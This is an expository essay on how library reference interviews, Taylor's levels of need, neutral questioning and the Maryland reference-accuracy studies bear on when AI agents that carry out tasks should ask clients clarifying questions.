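# What library reference interviews and requirements engineering teach about AI agents that ask clarifying questions

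## Why a first request often misstates the need

Helpers ask clarifying questions to find out what a client's request means or what it leaves out. Reference librarians ask them before and during a search, and software analysts ask them before programmers start to build. AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out a task over many steps, now face the same choice between asking and proceeding. All three may need to ask because a client's first request can be a poor guide to what the client needs.

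A single missing letter can make a request misstate the need. In a library chat from the mid-2000s, which researchers later found among several hundred transcripts from such services, a user who wanted driving classes asked whether a 15-year-old could start "diving" classes. The librarian searched for several minutes and reported that beginners' scuba classes start somewhere between the ages of 12 and 16, depending on how well the person swims. The librarian, who was a scuba diver, added that the range sounded right. After more waiting, the user logged off abruptly.

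### Slips, omissions and requests bent to fit

The missing r was a slip. Dewdney and Michell (1996), in *Oranges and peaches*, drew on several hundred records of reference interviews that had gone wrong, and many of the mishaps they describe involve confusion over a single word. A librarian who had spent the day weeding the sports shelves heard a request for books on Socrates as one for books on "soccer tees". Another heard a French speaker's "birth control" as "bird control". A request for statistics on whales could have meant Wales until the user explained that they wanted to know how many whales there are. A request for the life cycle of whales would have been clear, because countries do not have life cycles. Such mistakes happen only when both readings make sense in the sentence, and a 15-year-old may well want to learn either diving or driving. They are also more likely when the wrong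 reading is already on the listener's mind, as sport was for the librarian who heard "soccer tees" and scuba may have been for the librarian in the diving case.

Typing a request prevents confusion between words that sound alike, such as "Wales" and "whales." But "Blue Jays" can still mean birds or a baseball team, and typing errors cause new misunderstandings.

In an omission, the request is accurate but incomplete. Kilian, Elsweiler and Ruthven (2025), in *Right answers to wrong questions*, interviewed eight information desk workers at Munich Airport. One remembered a father who asked about his daughter's arrival and knew only that she was somewhere that sounded like a candy bar. The worker went through brands until they reached Milky Way, which led them to Milwaukee. But the worker still could not find the arrival time without knowing where the daughter changed planes, and the father had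 never asked his daughter that.

Sometimes a request leaves out a preference the person has not formed yet. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI interviewer for people who want to design their own social media feed. People confidently ask for "funny posts" without having thought about how much sarcasm they would tolerate. Popowski and colleagues connect this with what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step. A client asked about sarcasm has to make a decision, whereas the airport father could at best have supplied a fact he already knew.

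A misstated need is hardest to notice when the request looks complete. Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* calls this kind of request the "compromised need", which is the question as the client recasts it to suit what the system seems able to deliver. It is the last of four levels through which he thought an information need passes. In one of his examples, a request for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* turned into work on a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. The client had asked for a magazine because libraries have magazines. A librarian who only fetched it would have met the request without helping much with the proposal.

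Passengers at Munich airport did something similar without knowing it. Under a codeshare agreement, one airline sells seats on another airline's flight, and the ticket carries the seller's code. So a passenger asks "Where is Iberia?", the desk worker points to Iberia, and the flight turns out to be Vueling's, whose counter is another seven or eight minutes' walk away. Kilian and colleagues rightly separate such cases from unclear requests, because this passenger, if asked to clarify, would say "Iberia" again. Taylor's client may know that there is a proposal to write, whereas the passenger believes that the request is the need. When staff caught the mistake, they did so from the destination. Iberia flew from Munich only to Madrid, so staff who heard "Iberia to Barcelona" knew something was wrong. But some passengers who wanted help did not want to say where they were flying.

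Most of these stories are recollections from people who work at reference desks, who told them because they were memorable. Dewdney and Michell say they were not trying to measure how often such accidents happen.

Research on software and AI has two terms that describe much of this problem. An underspecified request leaves out something the result depends on, as "funny posts" does. A hidden requirement is something the client needs that the initial request does not state. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that write software for clients, illustrates the problem with a fictional commission in which the developer must find out which cancellations qualify for a refund. The two usually occur together, but the request for *Aviation Week* was complete in itself and still had a hidden requirement behind it, an entire company proposal.

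### What a librarian, an analyst and an agent each deliver

RUSA's *Definition of Reference* (2021), from the American Library Association's division for reference work, describes the librarian's job as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need". The reference interview is the conversation in which the librarian finds out what that need is, before and during the search. The user leaves with a fact, a book, a way of searching or the name of someone better placed to help. The librarian loses a few minutes to a misunderstanding, but the user can lose more, particularly if they go away satisfied with the wrong answer. The most concrete example comes from the airport, where one desk worker said it was not unusual for codeshare passengers to miss their flights after staff sent them to the wrong area.

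Requirements elicitation is the work of finding out what a software system must do. A requirements analyst talks to the clients who will pay for the system and the people who will use it, who may disagree, and typically writes a description that programmers build from. If the analyst makes a mistake, programmers can follow the description carefully and still build the wrong thing. The client may not see the problem until the software is running, when fixing it means paying for part of the work twice.

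An AI agent may write the software that an analyst would only have described, or act directly on the client's behalf. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a web browser, starts from the observation that such agents make reservations and send messages. The same agent works out what the client needs and does the work, and there may be no document in between for a second person to read and question. If the agent misunderstands, the client loses the time spent waiting for the result and checking it. If it has already sent a message, the client also has to explain the mistake to whoever received it.

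For an AI assistant that only answers in a chat, the stakes are usually lower. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test what assistants do when an open-ended query lacks crucial information. The assistant can guess what is missing, provide a range of information for the user to sort through, or ask. The researchers consider asking generally the best way to support the user's control over the outcome, but they concede that an experienced user may know the query is ambiguous and still prefer the most useful immediate answer, even if it relies on assumptions.

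Researchers who test agents on incomplete requests often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the client and answers the agent's questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, this model receives a personal profile and the original instruction, writes the opening request in that person's words, and replies to the agent in character. The agent sees only the dialogue. Li and colleagues' simulated client answers from a complete set of requirements, which the person asking for "funny posts" does not have.

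### Kinds of question

An open question lets the client answer in their own words, while a closed question limits the answer to yes, no or a set of choices. Radford and Connaway's *Are We Getting Warmer?* (2007) gives examples of both from library chats. "How are you hoping to use this information?" is open. "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" is closed because it offers only the state legislature or the national one. Practitioners do not always apply this distinction strictly. A draft of RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022) lists "What have you already found?" among closed or clarifying questions, although yes or no would not answer it.

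A closed question covers only what the helper has thought of, but it can still expose a mistake. "Do you mean scuba diving?" does not mention driving, but it would have shown the user how the librarian had read the request, and the user would have spotted the error before the search. Closed questions help much less with a compromised need. The client who asked for *Aviation Week* would truthfully answer yes to "Do you want the latest issue?" without revealing the underlying need.

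A neutral question works better for that client. Dervin and Dewdney (1986) proposed the technique for reference interviews in *Neutral questioning*. A neutral question is open in form, but it is always about the client's situation, the gap (what the client lacks), or the use the client will make of the answer. Lin (2019), in *A Sense-Making Technique for Reference Interview*, explains that this lets the user speak freely while the librarian controls the conversation by choosing the topic. "How are you hoping to use this information?" is therefore both open and neutral. "What sort of materials or formats are you interested in?", another question from the chats, is open but not neutral, because it invites the user to think about what the library stocks, which is how the need came to be compromised.

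A probing question builds on the client's last answer. One chat librarian asked whether the user was at university and then which year the user was in, which only makes sense if the first answer was yes. Requirements engineers call this a follow-up question, but librarians use that name for asking at the end whether the need has been met. The standard wording is "Does this completely answer your question?", and "satisfaction check" is a less confusing name for it. This check is the last chance to catch a mistake that earlier questions missed, but it works only if the client can recognise the mistake. The diving user could do so at once. A passenger given directions to the Iberia counter would have said yes without noticing anything wrong.

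### How an agent's conditions differ from those at a desk

Librarians developed their advice on asking questions for people who work at human speed, mostly with the client in front of them. An agent's situation differs in at least five ways that affect whether a question is worth asking.

- Speed of work. An agent can have a first version of a small program ready in minutes, sooner than many clients answer a message. A wrong guess then delays the client less than it would with a human programmer. On a longer job, the same speed means that a lot of work may rest on the wrong guess by the time anybody looks.

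- The cost of redoing the work. When programmers have built from a mistaken description, somebody pays their wages again. An agent can throw a draft away and start over for the price of the computing, provided that it has done nothing irreversible. The client's effort does not shrink in the same way, because somebody still has to read the draft closely enough to see what is wrong with it.

- The number of clients at once. The draft guidelines from RUSA tell a library worker to stop all other activities when a user arrives, and to fetch colleagues if demand is heavy. One AI model can serve a great many clients at the same moment, so a long interview with one of them need not hold up the rest. On the other hand, a hundred librarians have a hundred different blind spots, while a model that tends not to ask what a thing is for will carry that tendency into all its conversations.

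- Whether the client is present. A user at the desk answers in seconds and can interrupt when the search goes astray. A client who has handed over a long job may be asleep or in a meeting. Li and colleagues point out that clients may be unable to give continuous feedback over a long build, and in their test the agent has to finish its questions before it writes any software. In *PersonaCUABench* the agent may put questions to the simulated user while it is working in the browser.

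- Whether the helper can see the client. At a desk, a puzzled look is a correction of sorts, and a glance gives a rough idea of the user's age. The draft guidelines from RUSA warn that without visual cues an online conversation can slide into misunderstanding, confusion or a loss of rapport. An agent that works from text has the same handicap, though it may see things a librarian would not: the agents that Li and colleagues tested could look through a workspace of the client's files and data before asking anything. The librarian in the diving chat had neither the face nor the files, only a client who was still on the line.

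## Taylor's interviews with special librarians, 1968

The idea of the compromised need comes from Taylor's study of librarians who mostly served engineers. Taylor directed a centre for information science at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, and the US Air Force paid for the work. He wanted to know how one person finds out what another wants when that person cannot describe it precisely. He thought librarians had developed sophisticated ways of doing this, although some people believed that nobody could describe these methods.

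Taylor taped unstructured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with special librarians, who work for a company, laboratory or government agency and serve its staff. He wanted to learn what the librarians try to find out from a client, how the organisation of the library's files affects the conversation, and what kinds of answer clients will accept.

Taylor chose special librarians because they usually get substantive questions from motivated, critical clients who have some idea of what would count as an answer. These librarians also cannot find the material unless they understand the question. He left out public and university librarians because their teaching duties and staff shortages limit how far they can pursue a question.

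Interviewing special librarians was a sensible way to see negotiation at its fullest, but the interviews cannot show how often an ordinary library request needs any. The group was also narrow. In his full 1967 report, Taylor thanks ten people by name right after describing the interviews, and these were presumably the interviewees. Three worked for the aerospace firm TRW, and the others had employers such as RAND, Bell Laboratories and the Federal Aviation Agency. Librarians in such places often know their clients personally and can walk over to their offices. Taylor also heard only the librarians' side of each conversation, recalled from memory. He wrote that no quantitative data on the process existed. Researchers later began counting. In *Questions in Reference Interviews*, White classified 610 questions from interviews that preceded online searches.

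### The four levels of need

Taylor describes four levels, which shade into one another.

1. The visceral need is the actual need before the client has expressed it. It may be only a vague dissatisfaction, and the client probably cannot put it into words.
2. The conscious need is the client's own mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision. Spoken aloud, it would probably be ambiguous and rambling. At this stage people often talk to a colleague, hoping that the ambiguities will disappear as they talk.
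3. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms. The client may or may not be thinking yet about what the library can supply.
4. The compromised need is the request that reaches the library desk, often for a particular book, report or table.

The client who asked for *Aviation Week* might have moved through these levels. He might have started with a feeling that his company was missing something, then wondered whether it had to do with airlines. He could then have asked himself what the company would have to offer an airline to win its business, before going to the library desk and asking for a magazine.

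The librarian works backward from the compromised need to the formalized one and possibly to the conscious one. The librarian then has to compromise the question again, because the catalogue can still be searched only under certain terms. This second compromise should be better than the first, because the librarian understands both the need and the files.

The levels are the best-known part of the article, but they did not come from the interviews. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that they appear in Taylor's earlier work, where he credits them partly to another author. The article's wording fits this. Taylor says the filters described below emerged from the interviews, but he presents the levels as a general description, citing a 1961 paper by James W. Perry and his own 1962 article in a footnote. Pikas also complains that Taylor does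 not explain how he chose the interviewees or analysed what they said, and that he supports his conclusions with only a few quotations.

Later writers have cited the four levels more than anything else in the article. *A Timeless Topic in a Timeless Article* (Tyckoson, 2015) reports a study of the citations, which found that 32% concerned the levels and 21% the negotiation of questions. Tyckoson writes that Taylor interviewed researchers about how they look for information, but Taylor interviewed the librarians who helped them. The levels are a plausible account of what happens in a client's mind, but nobody in Taylor's study observed a client passing through them.

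### The five filters

The filters are more likely to be based on the interviews. They are five kinds of information that librarians try to get from a client before searching: the subject, the client's motivation, the client's personal characteristics, how the request fits the library's files, and what sort of answer the client will accept. Taylor lists them roughly in the order they come up, though one remark from the client may help with several.

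One librarian's story shows how the subject filter works. A client said he was interested in "contact terminals", a vague term for fittings that connect wires. The librarian asked whether he meant the spring terminals used in jacks and plugs. The client said no and mentioned binding posts. The librarian then suggested soldered terminals, but the client said he meant the wrapped type, in which the wire is wound around a post. After a few exchanges like this, the librarian had an idea of what the client was talking about.

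Both of the librarian's closed questions contained a wrong guess, but each drew out a detail the client had not thought to give. Guessing worked because the librarian had practical experience in radio engineering and knew what kinds of terminal there were. A librarian without that experience would have needed an open question, perhaps a request to describe the part. The actual conversation may have been less tidy, since the librarian was reconstructing it and told Taylor "I probably asked him".

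The story ends once the librarian knows which terminals the client meant, but the librarian still doesn't know what the client wanted to find out about them. To learn that, the librarian asks why the client needs the information, which is Taylor's motivation filter. An engineer choosing a terminal for a new design needs different material from one investigating a failed connection. Taylor calls this filter probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. One client asked for an address from a directory and ended up with a search on molds. Another wanted to check that a place existed, when the real subject was rat repellents.

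Personal characteristics include the client's position in the organisation, what they already know and whether they have used the library before. These affect which questions the librarian can ask and which material will suit the client. One interviewee described a vice president for research who sent a highly competent researcher to the library as a messenger. The researcher might not know why the vice president wanted the information, so even skilful questioning would not reveal it. The librarian had to bring the vice president into the conversation without making the researcher look bad.

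The librarian has to translate the request into the terms under which the library has stored its material. The client with the terminals would have found nothing if the index listed them only under "wrapped connections". One librarian compared the negotiation to a game of chess in which only the librarian knows the rules. Another said that "we redefine the problem to match the search strategy". Taylor thought this remark could redefine librarianship if taken at face value. But a librarian who changes the problem too much to suit the files compromises the need in much the same way as the client did.

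The last filter concerns the form of the answer. When a client needs something in 30 minutes, the deadline largely determines what the librarian can deliver and how much the librarian can ask. People working in their own field may want a full search, but those who must give an opinion on a neighbouring field usually want a review article. In another of Taylor's examples, a student needed a concise definition of Gaussian curvature, which describes how a surface bends. The woman helping him had the right subject but looked for the wrong kind of answer, in a book of mathematical tables. When he explained that it was a theory and not a measurement, she gave him a mathematical dictionary instead.

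### Inquiries, commands and subject knowledge

Taylor proposed that an inquiry is "a description of an area of doubt", open to negotiation and liable to change as the client learns more. He objected to treating it as a command, which asks for a specific item that the client has already decided will meet the need. Once the library hands over that item, the process ends and the client is satisfied "by definition". If Taylor is right, one good question at the start will not be enough, because an answer that suited the client then may no longer suit them after the first search. He described librarians pausing to make a brief search, then asking the client "Is this what you mean?"

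One librarian Taylor interviewed thought that a written request did not help "one bit", because writing gives no feedback. Librarians need a dialogue to be sure they have understood a question, the interviewee said, although people assume that writing it down makes it clear.

Taylor admits that his view of inquiries is an assumption that seemed intuitively valid to him. He had some evidence from about twenty undergraduates on his course, who recorded their own searches. One wanted to know how a Philco differential amplifier worked in a particular digital memory unit. When the student ran out of specific information, the question became how to analyse a transistor differential amplifier in general. The student may have been settling for what the library had rather than discovering what they needed. Taylor had also told the students beforehand that their questions might change, and he discusses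 only four of the records. They show that questions can change, but not how often they do so without prompting.

Taylor has firmer support for his claim that clients present a compromised need because of how they see the librarian. Unless they know the librarian well, they tend to start with a definite request, even for a specific publication. One interviewee said, "For most people, I am the information system." A client who sees the librarian as a colleague will start with a rambling, ambiguous description that is closer to the conscious need, and the two can work from there.

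That kind of acceptance seems to require subject knowledge, which also helps with the questions, as it did with the contact terminals. One specialist claimed that a person with a technical background handles a technical subject more thoroughly and in less than half the time, though this was an opinion and not a measurement. But subject knowledge can also make a misreading more convincing, as it did for the scuba diver who answered the question about "diving" classes.

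### From motivation to neutral questions

If motivation is the most critical filter, a librarian needs a way to ask about it. Taylor says this takes subtlety but gives little advice on wording. Brenda Dervin began teaching librarians a method in 1981, and over the next five years she, Patricia Dewdney and Catherine Ross trained more than seven hundred librarians across North America. In a 1986 article on the theory behind the method, Dervin and Dewdney start from Taylor's problem of finding out what the client really wants to know, and treat looking for information as part of making sense of a situation. In their account, people get stuck at a gap, need something to get past it, and then use what they find.

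For the *Aviation Week* client, a neutral question about the situation might be "What are you working on?", and the client would probably mention the proposal. "What do you need to find out?" is about the gap and might bring up the airlines. "What will you do with the magazine once you have it?" is about the use and could show that one issue will not be nearly enough. None of these questions requires the librarian to guess that a proposal exists or the client to know what else the library could offer.

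Dewdney tested the training in a field experiment with 24 reference librarians at three public libraries in Ontario. Some learned neutral questioning, others learned a set of interview skills adapted from counselling, and a control group had no training. She recorded the librarians' conversations with 334 users before and after the training, and 236 of the users filled in a questionnaire. Users received significantly more helpful answers from the librarians who had learned neutral questioning than from either other group. Those librarians also used all the skills they had learned more often than before. However, ratings were already fairly high before the training, and their fall in the control group may explain some of the difference. With only 24 librarians in three groups, a few unusually good interviewers could also have affected the result.

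A simpler way to ask about motivation would be "Why do you want this information?", but librarians are often told to avoid this question. Dewdney and Michell (1997) explain the reason in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*. Their argument is theoretical and draws partly on speech act theory, the study of what people do by saying things. A "why" question is ambiguous because the listener has to work out why the speaker is asking. The librarian may want a detail that will help the search, but the user may hear a demand for justification or a hint that the request is odd. A user who hears it that way may become hostile, and *Real Questions, Real Needs* (2005), a student's summary of the article, gives "None of your business" as a possible reply. Even a friendly user may say "Because my teacher told me to", which doesn't help the librarian.

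Dewdney and Michell suggest two ways that librarians can still ask about users' reasons. The first is to give the question a context, so that the user can see why the librarian is asking. For example, a librarian could explain that the library has both medical and general books on a disease before asking what the user needs the information for. The second is neutral questioning, which can bring out the same reasons without the word "why".

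Taylor suggested that ELIZA, an early program that held typed conversations, could ask users "What do you intend to do with this information?" The answer might supply extra search terms. He thought that having to answer would force users to define and analyse what they were looking for, even if the program could do little with the answer.

### Wilson's objection

Some of Taylor's interviewees believed that a librarian should be "eternally suspicious" that clients are not asking for what they want. Patrick Wilson rejected that as a general policy in a 1986 article, *The Face Value Rule in Reference Work*. Morgenstern (2009), in *Journal Article Review*, quotes his Face Value Rule as "information requested is information wanted". Under this rule, the librarian should interview only to clarify the wording of the request. Wilson contrasted it with a Purpose Rule, which treats a request for a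 particular source as a means to a further purpose. He thought the librarian should ask about that purpose only with "special reason to suspect ignorance or incompetence about sources". He argued that users may have good reasons to keep their purposes private and may resent a librarian who insists on knowing them.

Wilson therefore objects mainly to the motivation filter. The questions about contact terminals would pass his test, because the librarian was finding out what the client's words meant. Many requests also need no interview. Radford and Connaway quote a chat user who could not find the Writ of Execution form among a set of online forms. The librarian replied with the form's number and a link. Asking why the user wanted it would have delayed the answer and might have been unwelcome, since courts use such writs to enforce judgments.

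Wilson's exception can fail because a librarian may have no special reason for suspicion even when the client needs something else. Brown (2008), in *The Reference Interview*, imagines a high school student who asks for the latest issue of *Time*. The student is writing a paper on the war in Iraq and would do better with a database of articles, but nothing in the request shows this. Students might ask for *Time* because they think it will be enough, or because they know it will not but are afraid of looking stupid. Taylor concedes that clients may well know exactly which book they want, but argues that they rarely know how the library organises its material. A sincere, precise request can therefore come from someone who does not know that a better source exists.

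Ross, who had taught neutral questioning with Dervin, argued in 2003 that librarians should interview users in almost every case. By Morgenstern's account, she accepted that some users ask for exactly what they need, but cited a figure of about 40% for those who do not. Dewdney and Michell wrote in 1996 that earlier studies suggested about half of initial queries require an interview. Halldorsson and Murfin cite an observational study in a university library where 25% of questions were "indirect", meaning that the request hid the actual need. These figures measure slightly different things, but they all imply that a librarian could safely take a large share of users' requests literally.

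Ross replied that interviewing saves time even at a busy desk, because librarians don't waste time searching for the wrong thing. Suppose that 40 of every 100 requests are misleading and that one question would correct each one. Asking everyone then takes 100 questions and prevents 40 wasted searches, so it saves time if a wasted search takes more than two and a half times as long as a question, as it often will at a library desk. Wilson's point about privacy is harder to answer with arithmetic, because the people who would mind the question may be among the 60 who didn't need it.

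## The Maryland tests of reference accuracy and the training that followed

Ross's case for interviewing almost everyone rests on the assumption that librarians who ask questions give better answers. In 1983 the Maryland State Department of Education checked how often the state's public libraries answered questions correctly and recorded what librarians did in each conversation. The department then trained some of them to negotiate questions and tested the libraries again.

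### Testers who pose as library users

In unobtrusive testing, people posing as ordinary users ask library staff questions that the researchers already have the answers to. Staff may know that testing will happen at some point, but not which users are testers. Terence Crowley first tried this on reference librarians in 1967. Before that, libraries had mostly relied on user surveys, whose results were nearly always flattering. In *Voices from the Other Side*, a study of New Zealand libraries, Bidwell (2007) cites one explanation, that users were so pleased with any help that they could not tell good service from bad.

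The tests were secret because people who know about a test try harder. Terry Weech and Herbert Goldhor confirmed this in 1984, when they asked some of the best public libraries in Illinois the same questions both openly and in disguise. The libraries gave fewer correct answers to the disguised questions, though the difference was not large.

Thomas Childers, Crowley's early collaborator, later reviewed more than sixty of these studies. *Scouting the Perimeters of Unobtrusive Study of Reference* (Childers, 1991) reports that most of them found 50 to 60% of answers acceptable. Peter Hernon and Charles McClure had named this finding the "55 percent rule" in a 1986 article. In their own test, library students asked staff at libraries that receive US government publications 390 questions, chosen so that those publications could answer them. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided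 Less Frequently Than Expected*, a review of the article, reports that the staff answered 241 correctly, or 62%, which is somewhat better than the rule.

Childers found that wrong answers were relatively rare, so the rule does not mean that librarians answered wrongly 45% of the time. More often, staff did not attempt an answer and said that the book was out on loan or that the library did not handle that kind of question. Scores could rise to 75% when researchers counted a referral to an outside source as correct.

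### The 1983 survey

The Maryland survey began when several library administrators asked the department in 1981 to help them measure their own reference service. After a pilot in five library systems, testers put the same 40 questions to 60 branches across the state, half in person and half by telephone. Dyson (1999), in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*, gives the total as 2,400 questions. The branches belonged to 22 of Maryland's 24 public library systems; the other two chose not to take part. The department described the questions as "moderately difficult", but staff could find the answers in a few basic reference sources, as Arthur (1990) notes in *Peer Coaching in a University Reference Department*.

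Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward, who published the results in 1985, graded responses on a ten-step scale. A correct answer with its source ranked first, then a correct answer without its source, then a source in which the user could find the answer. Partial answers and directions to other parts of the library ranked lower. An incorrect answer ranked ninth, one step above sending the user away with no answer and no directions. A later test at Illinois State University ranked incorrect answers last, below finding nothing. The Illinois order seems better for users, because somebody who leaves with nothing at least knows to keep looking.

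Librarians answered 55% of the questions correctly. They were more often right when they asked probing and open questions, paraphrased the request, seemed interested in it and comfortable with it, and checked at the end whether the user was satisfied. Accuracy had no clear connection with the size of the reference collection, the number of staff, how busy the library was or how long the librarian spent on the question.

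Gers and Seward found that librarians who negotiated the question gave a correct answer 62% of the time, while those who didn't negotiate almost never gave one. Librarians negotiated in 49% of encounters. Only 12% of librarians made a satisfaction check, and they were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't make one.

The satisfaction-check figures fit the overall result, since 12% of encounters at 76% accuracy and 88% at 52% average 55%. The negotiation figures do not fit, because if librarians had negotiated half of all the questions, answered 62% of those correctly and got almost none of the others right, the total would have been about 30%. The negotiation figures therefore probably cover only some of the questions, possibly those where the tester opened with something vague and gave the real question only if the librarian asked.

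That would explain why librarians who did not negotiate were almost never right, even though many ordinary requests can be taken literally. They had not heard the real question. On this reading, the gap between 62% and almost nothing shows how much negotiation helps when the first request hides the need, but it is a poor guide to how much it helps when the request is already clear.

The satisfaction check may well have improved accuracy by giving testers a chance to say no, so that the librarian could try again. But librarians are probably also more willing to ask whether an answer is the right one when they find it convincing than when they suspect it is poor. Careful librarians may also both search better and check more often. Gers and Seward's comparison cannot separate these explanations.

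Testers were probably also better than real users at spotting a failed answer, because they had an exact question. A user who asks for the population of a town and gets an outdated figure would most likely say yes and leave. *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users* (Logan, Barrett and Pagotto, 2019) cites an earlier study of library chats in which the check was associated with higher user satisfaction, but a satisfied user may still have the wrong answer.

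### Three days of training

The department created a three-day workshop, "Better Communication Equals Better Reference", to teach the behaviours associated with correct answers. More than two hundred staff from fourteen library systems took it. They practised on questions from real users, playing the librarian, the user or an observer. They also had assignments before and between sessions.

The training was mostly ordinary role-play, but the department also planned follow-up after the workshop. Arthur cites research showing that people often fail to use workshop skills at work unless someone observes them and gives feedback. Trainees therefore got a checklist of the behaviours, an action plan, and coaching from managers and peers. In peer coaching, two colleagues agree to help each other apply what they learned, typically by watching each other at the desk and commenting afterwards. Dyson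 calls this the cornerstone of the training, because a new way of talking to users feels awkward at first and may not work straight away.

The department surveyed the same 60 branches again. Librarians who had taken the workshop answered more than 77% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for those who had not. Dyson attributes the difference to the workshop. This is stronger evidence than the 1983 correlations, because the department changed what some librarians did and then measured their accuracy. Untrained librarians scored five points above the 1983 statewide figure, so trained librarians might have improved a little even without the workshop.

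The 17-point gap may still overstate the effect. Dyson does not say that the department picked trainees at random, and the libraries that sent staff may have been the ones that already cared most about reference work. Dyson also gives no separate 1983 score for the people who later took the course. If they started above 55%, they gained less than the gap suggests. We also can't tell how much of the gain came from asking better questions, because trainees learned in the same three days to show interest in users and check whether they were satisfied, and then had coaching on all of it.

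Supervisors may have mattered too. Dyson reports "strong anecdotal evidence" that supervisors in the best-performing library supported the behaviours, and several libraries wrote the behaviours into job descriptions. But a manager who takes these steps is probably attentive in other ways that also help users find answers.

By 1994 the department had run four surveys with more than 11,000 questions. The lowest score of any library system that year was higher than the best score in 1983, and the behaviours were still very strongly correlated with good performance. This statewide improvement is harder to credit to the training than the earlier gap between trained and untrained staff. Over those eleven years libraries also acquired computer catalogues and CD-ROM databases, which may have made some answers easier to find.

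Another library system's accuracy rose similarly after it trained its staff in 1990. Weinberg Memorial Library's *Information Update* (1995), a university library newsletter, reports that the system's accuracy in tests by "secret patrons" reached 76% in 1991 and 86% in 1993, up 20% from a test in 1989. The newsletter gives no scores for untrained staff.

Hernon and McClure tested staff in government documents and general reference departments, trained them and tested them again, but the training had no effect. Childers describes this as probably the most prominent experiment of its kind. Coaching might explain why Maryland's results were better, but it was built into the whole programme, so the second survey could not show what the workshop would have achieved alone.

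Other libraries adopted the Maryland approach anyway. Temple University in Philadelphia tried peer coaching in spring 1989, and about half of its reference staff took part for the whole semester. They felt awkward about being watched, but Arthur writes that it made them more aware of how they negotiated questions. When the desk was busy, users kept approaching the coach for help. Temple relied on participants' own accounts and did not test whether their answers improved. In 2002, Nextgov's *E-learning aimed at librarians* reported that Maryland's three-day course had been running for about 20 years and had become the basis for similar courses nationwide, and that a coalition of the state's libraries was preparing an online version.

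### What students saw at the reference desk

The Maryland testers asked set questions and reported on the answers, whereas library students in the University of Western Ontario's Library Visit Study asked questions they wanted answered for themselves. The study grew out of an exercise meant to show future librarians what being a user feels like. Each student visited a Canadian library of their choice, asked a question unrelated to their course, and wrote a step-by-step account of what happened. They also noted what had helped or hindered them and filled in a questionnaire.

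*The Library Visit Study* (Nilsen, 2004) combines 261 visits made in 1991–1993 and 1998–2000. The researchers counted a visit as a success if the student would return to the same staff member with another question, and treated "not sure" as a no. The success rate was 60% in the first period and 69% in the second.

Librarians asked clarifying questions in 51% of the earlier visits and 48% of the later ones. Even a single question counted as an interview. The rates were close to the 49% that Gers and Seward had found in Maryland, although these visits used different questions and took place in another country. In 40 online visits in 2003, mostly by email, librarians conducted an interview only 8 times.

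Students who did not want to return tended to describe the same problems. Often the librarian had skipped the interview and taken the first request at face value. Catherine Ross, one of the researchers, describes a typical case in the foreword to Bidwell's study, in which the staff member types a few words from the user's question into the catalogue, then silently hands over a list of call numbers, which show where books are on the shelves.

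Such a librarian has also made an unmonitored referral, which means sending the user to a source without checking that they find it or that it answers the question. Unmonitored referrals occurred in 37% of the 261 visits. One student wrote, "I felt like dropping out of [library school]!" after a visit that produced nothing near the right subject.

Probably only about a third of librarians made a satisfaction check, which is still three times the rate in Maryland, perhaps because the Canadian researchers counted more kinds of remark. Nilsen's table gives 36% for "lack of follow-up", which would mean that most librarians did check, but the label is probably wrong. Patricia Dewdney and Ross had earlier reported that some version of the question came up in only 37% of visits, and Logan and colleagues read the corresponding figure for online visits as the share that included a check.

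Even inviting the user to return could have repaired some of these visits. Bidwell's foreword gives the example "Come back if this doesn't answer your question," which takes a few seconds to say but works only if the user does come back.

Ross and Dewdney came to think that some librarians were not trying to find an answer. In a 1998 article, they used the term "negative closure" for ways of ending the conversation without giving the user a helpful answer. A librarian might suggest that the user should have looked elsewhere first, warn that the information probably doesn't exist, or simply turn away. One common method, the unmonitored referral, ended 44 of the 100 visits they examined. They also suspected that teaching users to search for themselves gave busy librarians an excuse to send users away before those users had found anything.

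Negative closure complicates the case for training. Dyson blames incorrect answers mainly on librarians who lack certain skills or cannot apply them consistently. A workshop can help with that, but it may do little for librarians who know how to ask an open question and would rather the user left. But Ross and Dewdney had only the users' side of these conversations, and a librarian who pointed someone to a shelf may have thought that was enough.

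The visits were more natural than the Maryland tests, but the students were not typical users. They had chosen to become librarians and knew they would have to write about the service. The study also did not grade answers for accuracy, so it is better evidence of how often librarians skip the interview than of how skipping it affects accuracy. The pattern does not seem limited to Canada. Bidwell based the New Zealand study on the same exercise, using distance-learning students from around the country in 2003, and Ross was struck by how similar the findings were.

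### Objections to the 55 percent rule

Childers helped to establish unobtrusive testing but thought the 55% figure had led people to claim too much about reference work in general. Most tests used short, factual questions with one unambiguous answer, and he estimated that only an eighth of the requests at a public library desk were like this. Other researchers had counted far more in public libraries, with 54% of telephone questions in one study and 48% of questions asked in person in another. University libraries seem to get fewer of them. *Can We Get There From Here* (Rettig, 1991) cites an estimate that more than two-thirds of the questions these libraries receive are requests for material on a subject or for help using the library's sources.

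This is an even bigger problem for anyone studying the reference interview. Researchers preferred unambiguous questions partly because librarians would have little reason to clarify them, which kept the conversations comparable. A librarian could therefore do well on many of these tests without interviewing well. A few researchers included vaguer requests, such as one for material for a ten-page paper on participative management. Those are closer to what users bring to the desk, but it is harder to say what counts as a correct answer.

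Even the answer to a simple question can be hard to mark. In Childers's example, a caller asks for the postal abbreviation for Alaska. The librarian might say "A, K", or might add that both letters are capitals with no space or full stop. Childers recommended giving librarians the benefit of the doubt, but admitted that this could misrepresent the service a user gets.

Individual libraries and librarians have scored anywhere from 0 to 100%, and Maryland's trained staff scored well above 55%, so that figure is not a fixed limit. But low scores continued after the 1980s. Nilsen cites a 2002 study by Kaske and Arnold in which testers put 12 questions to the chat and email services of 36 libraries. The chat services answered 54.8% correctly and the email services 59.8%.

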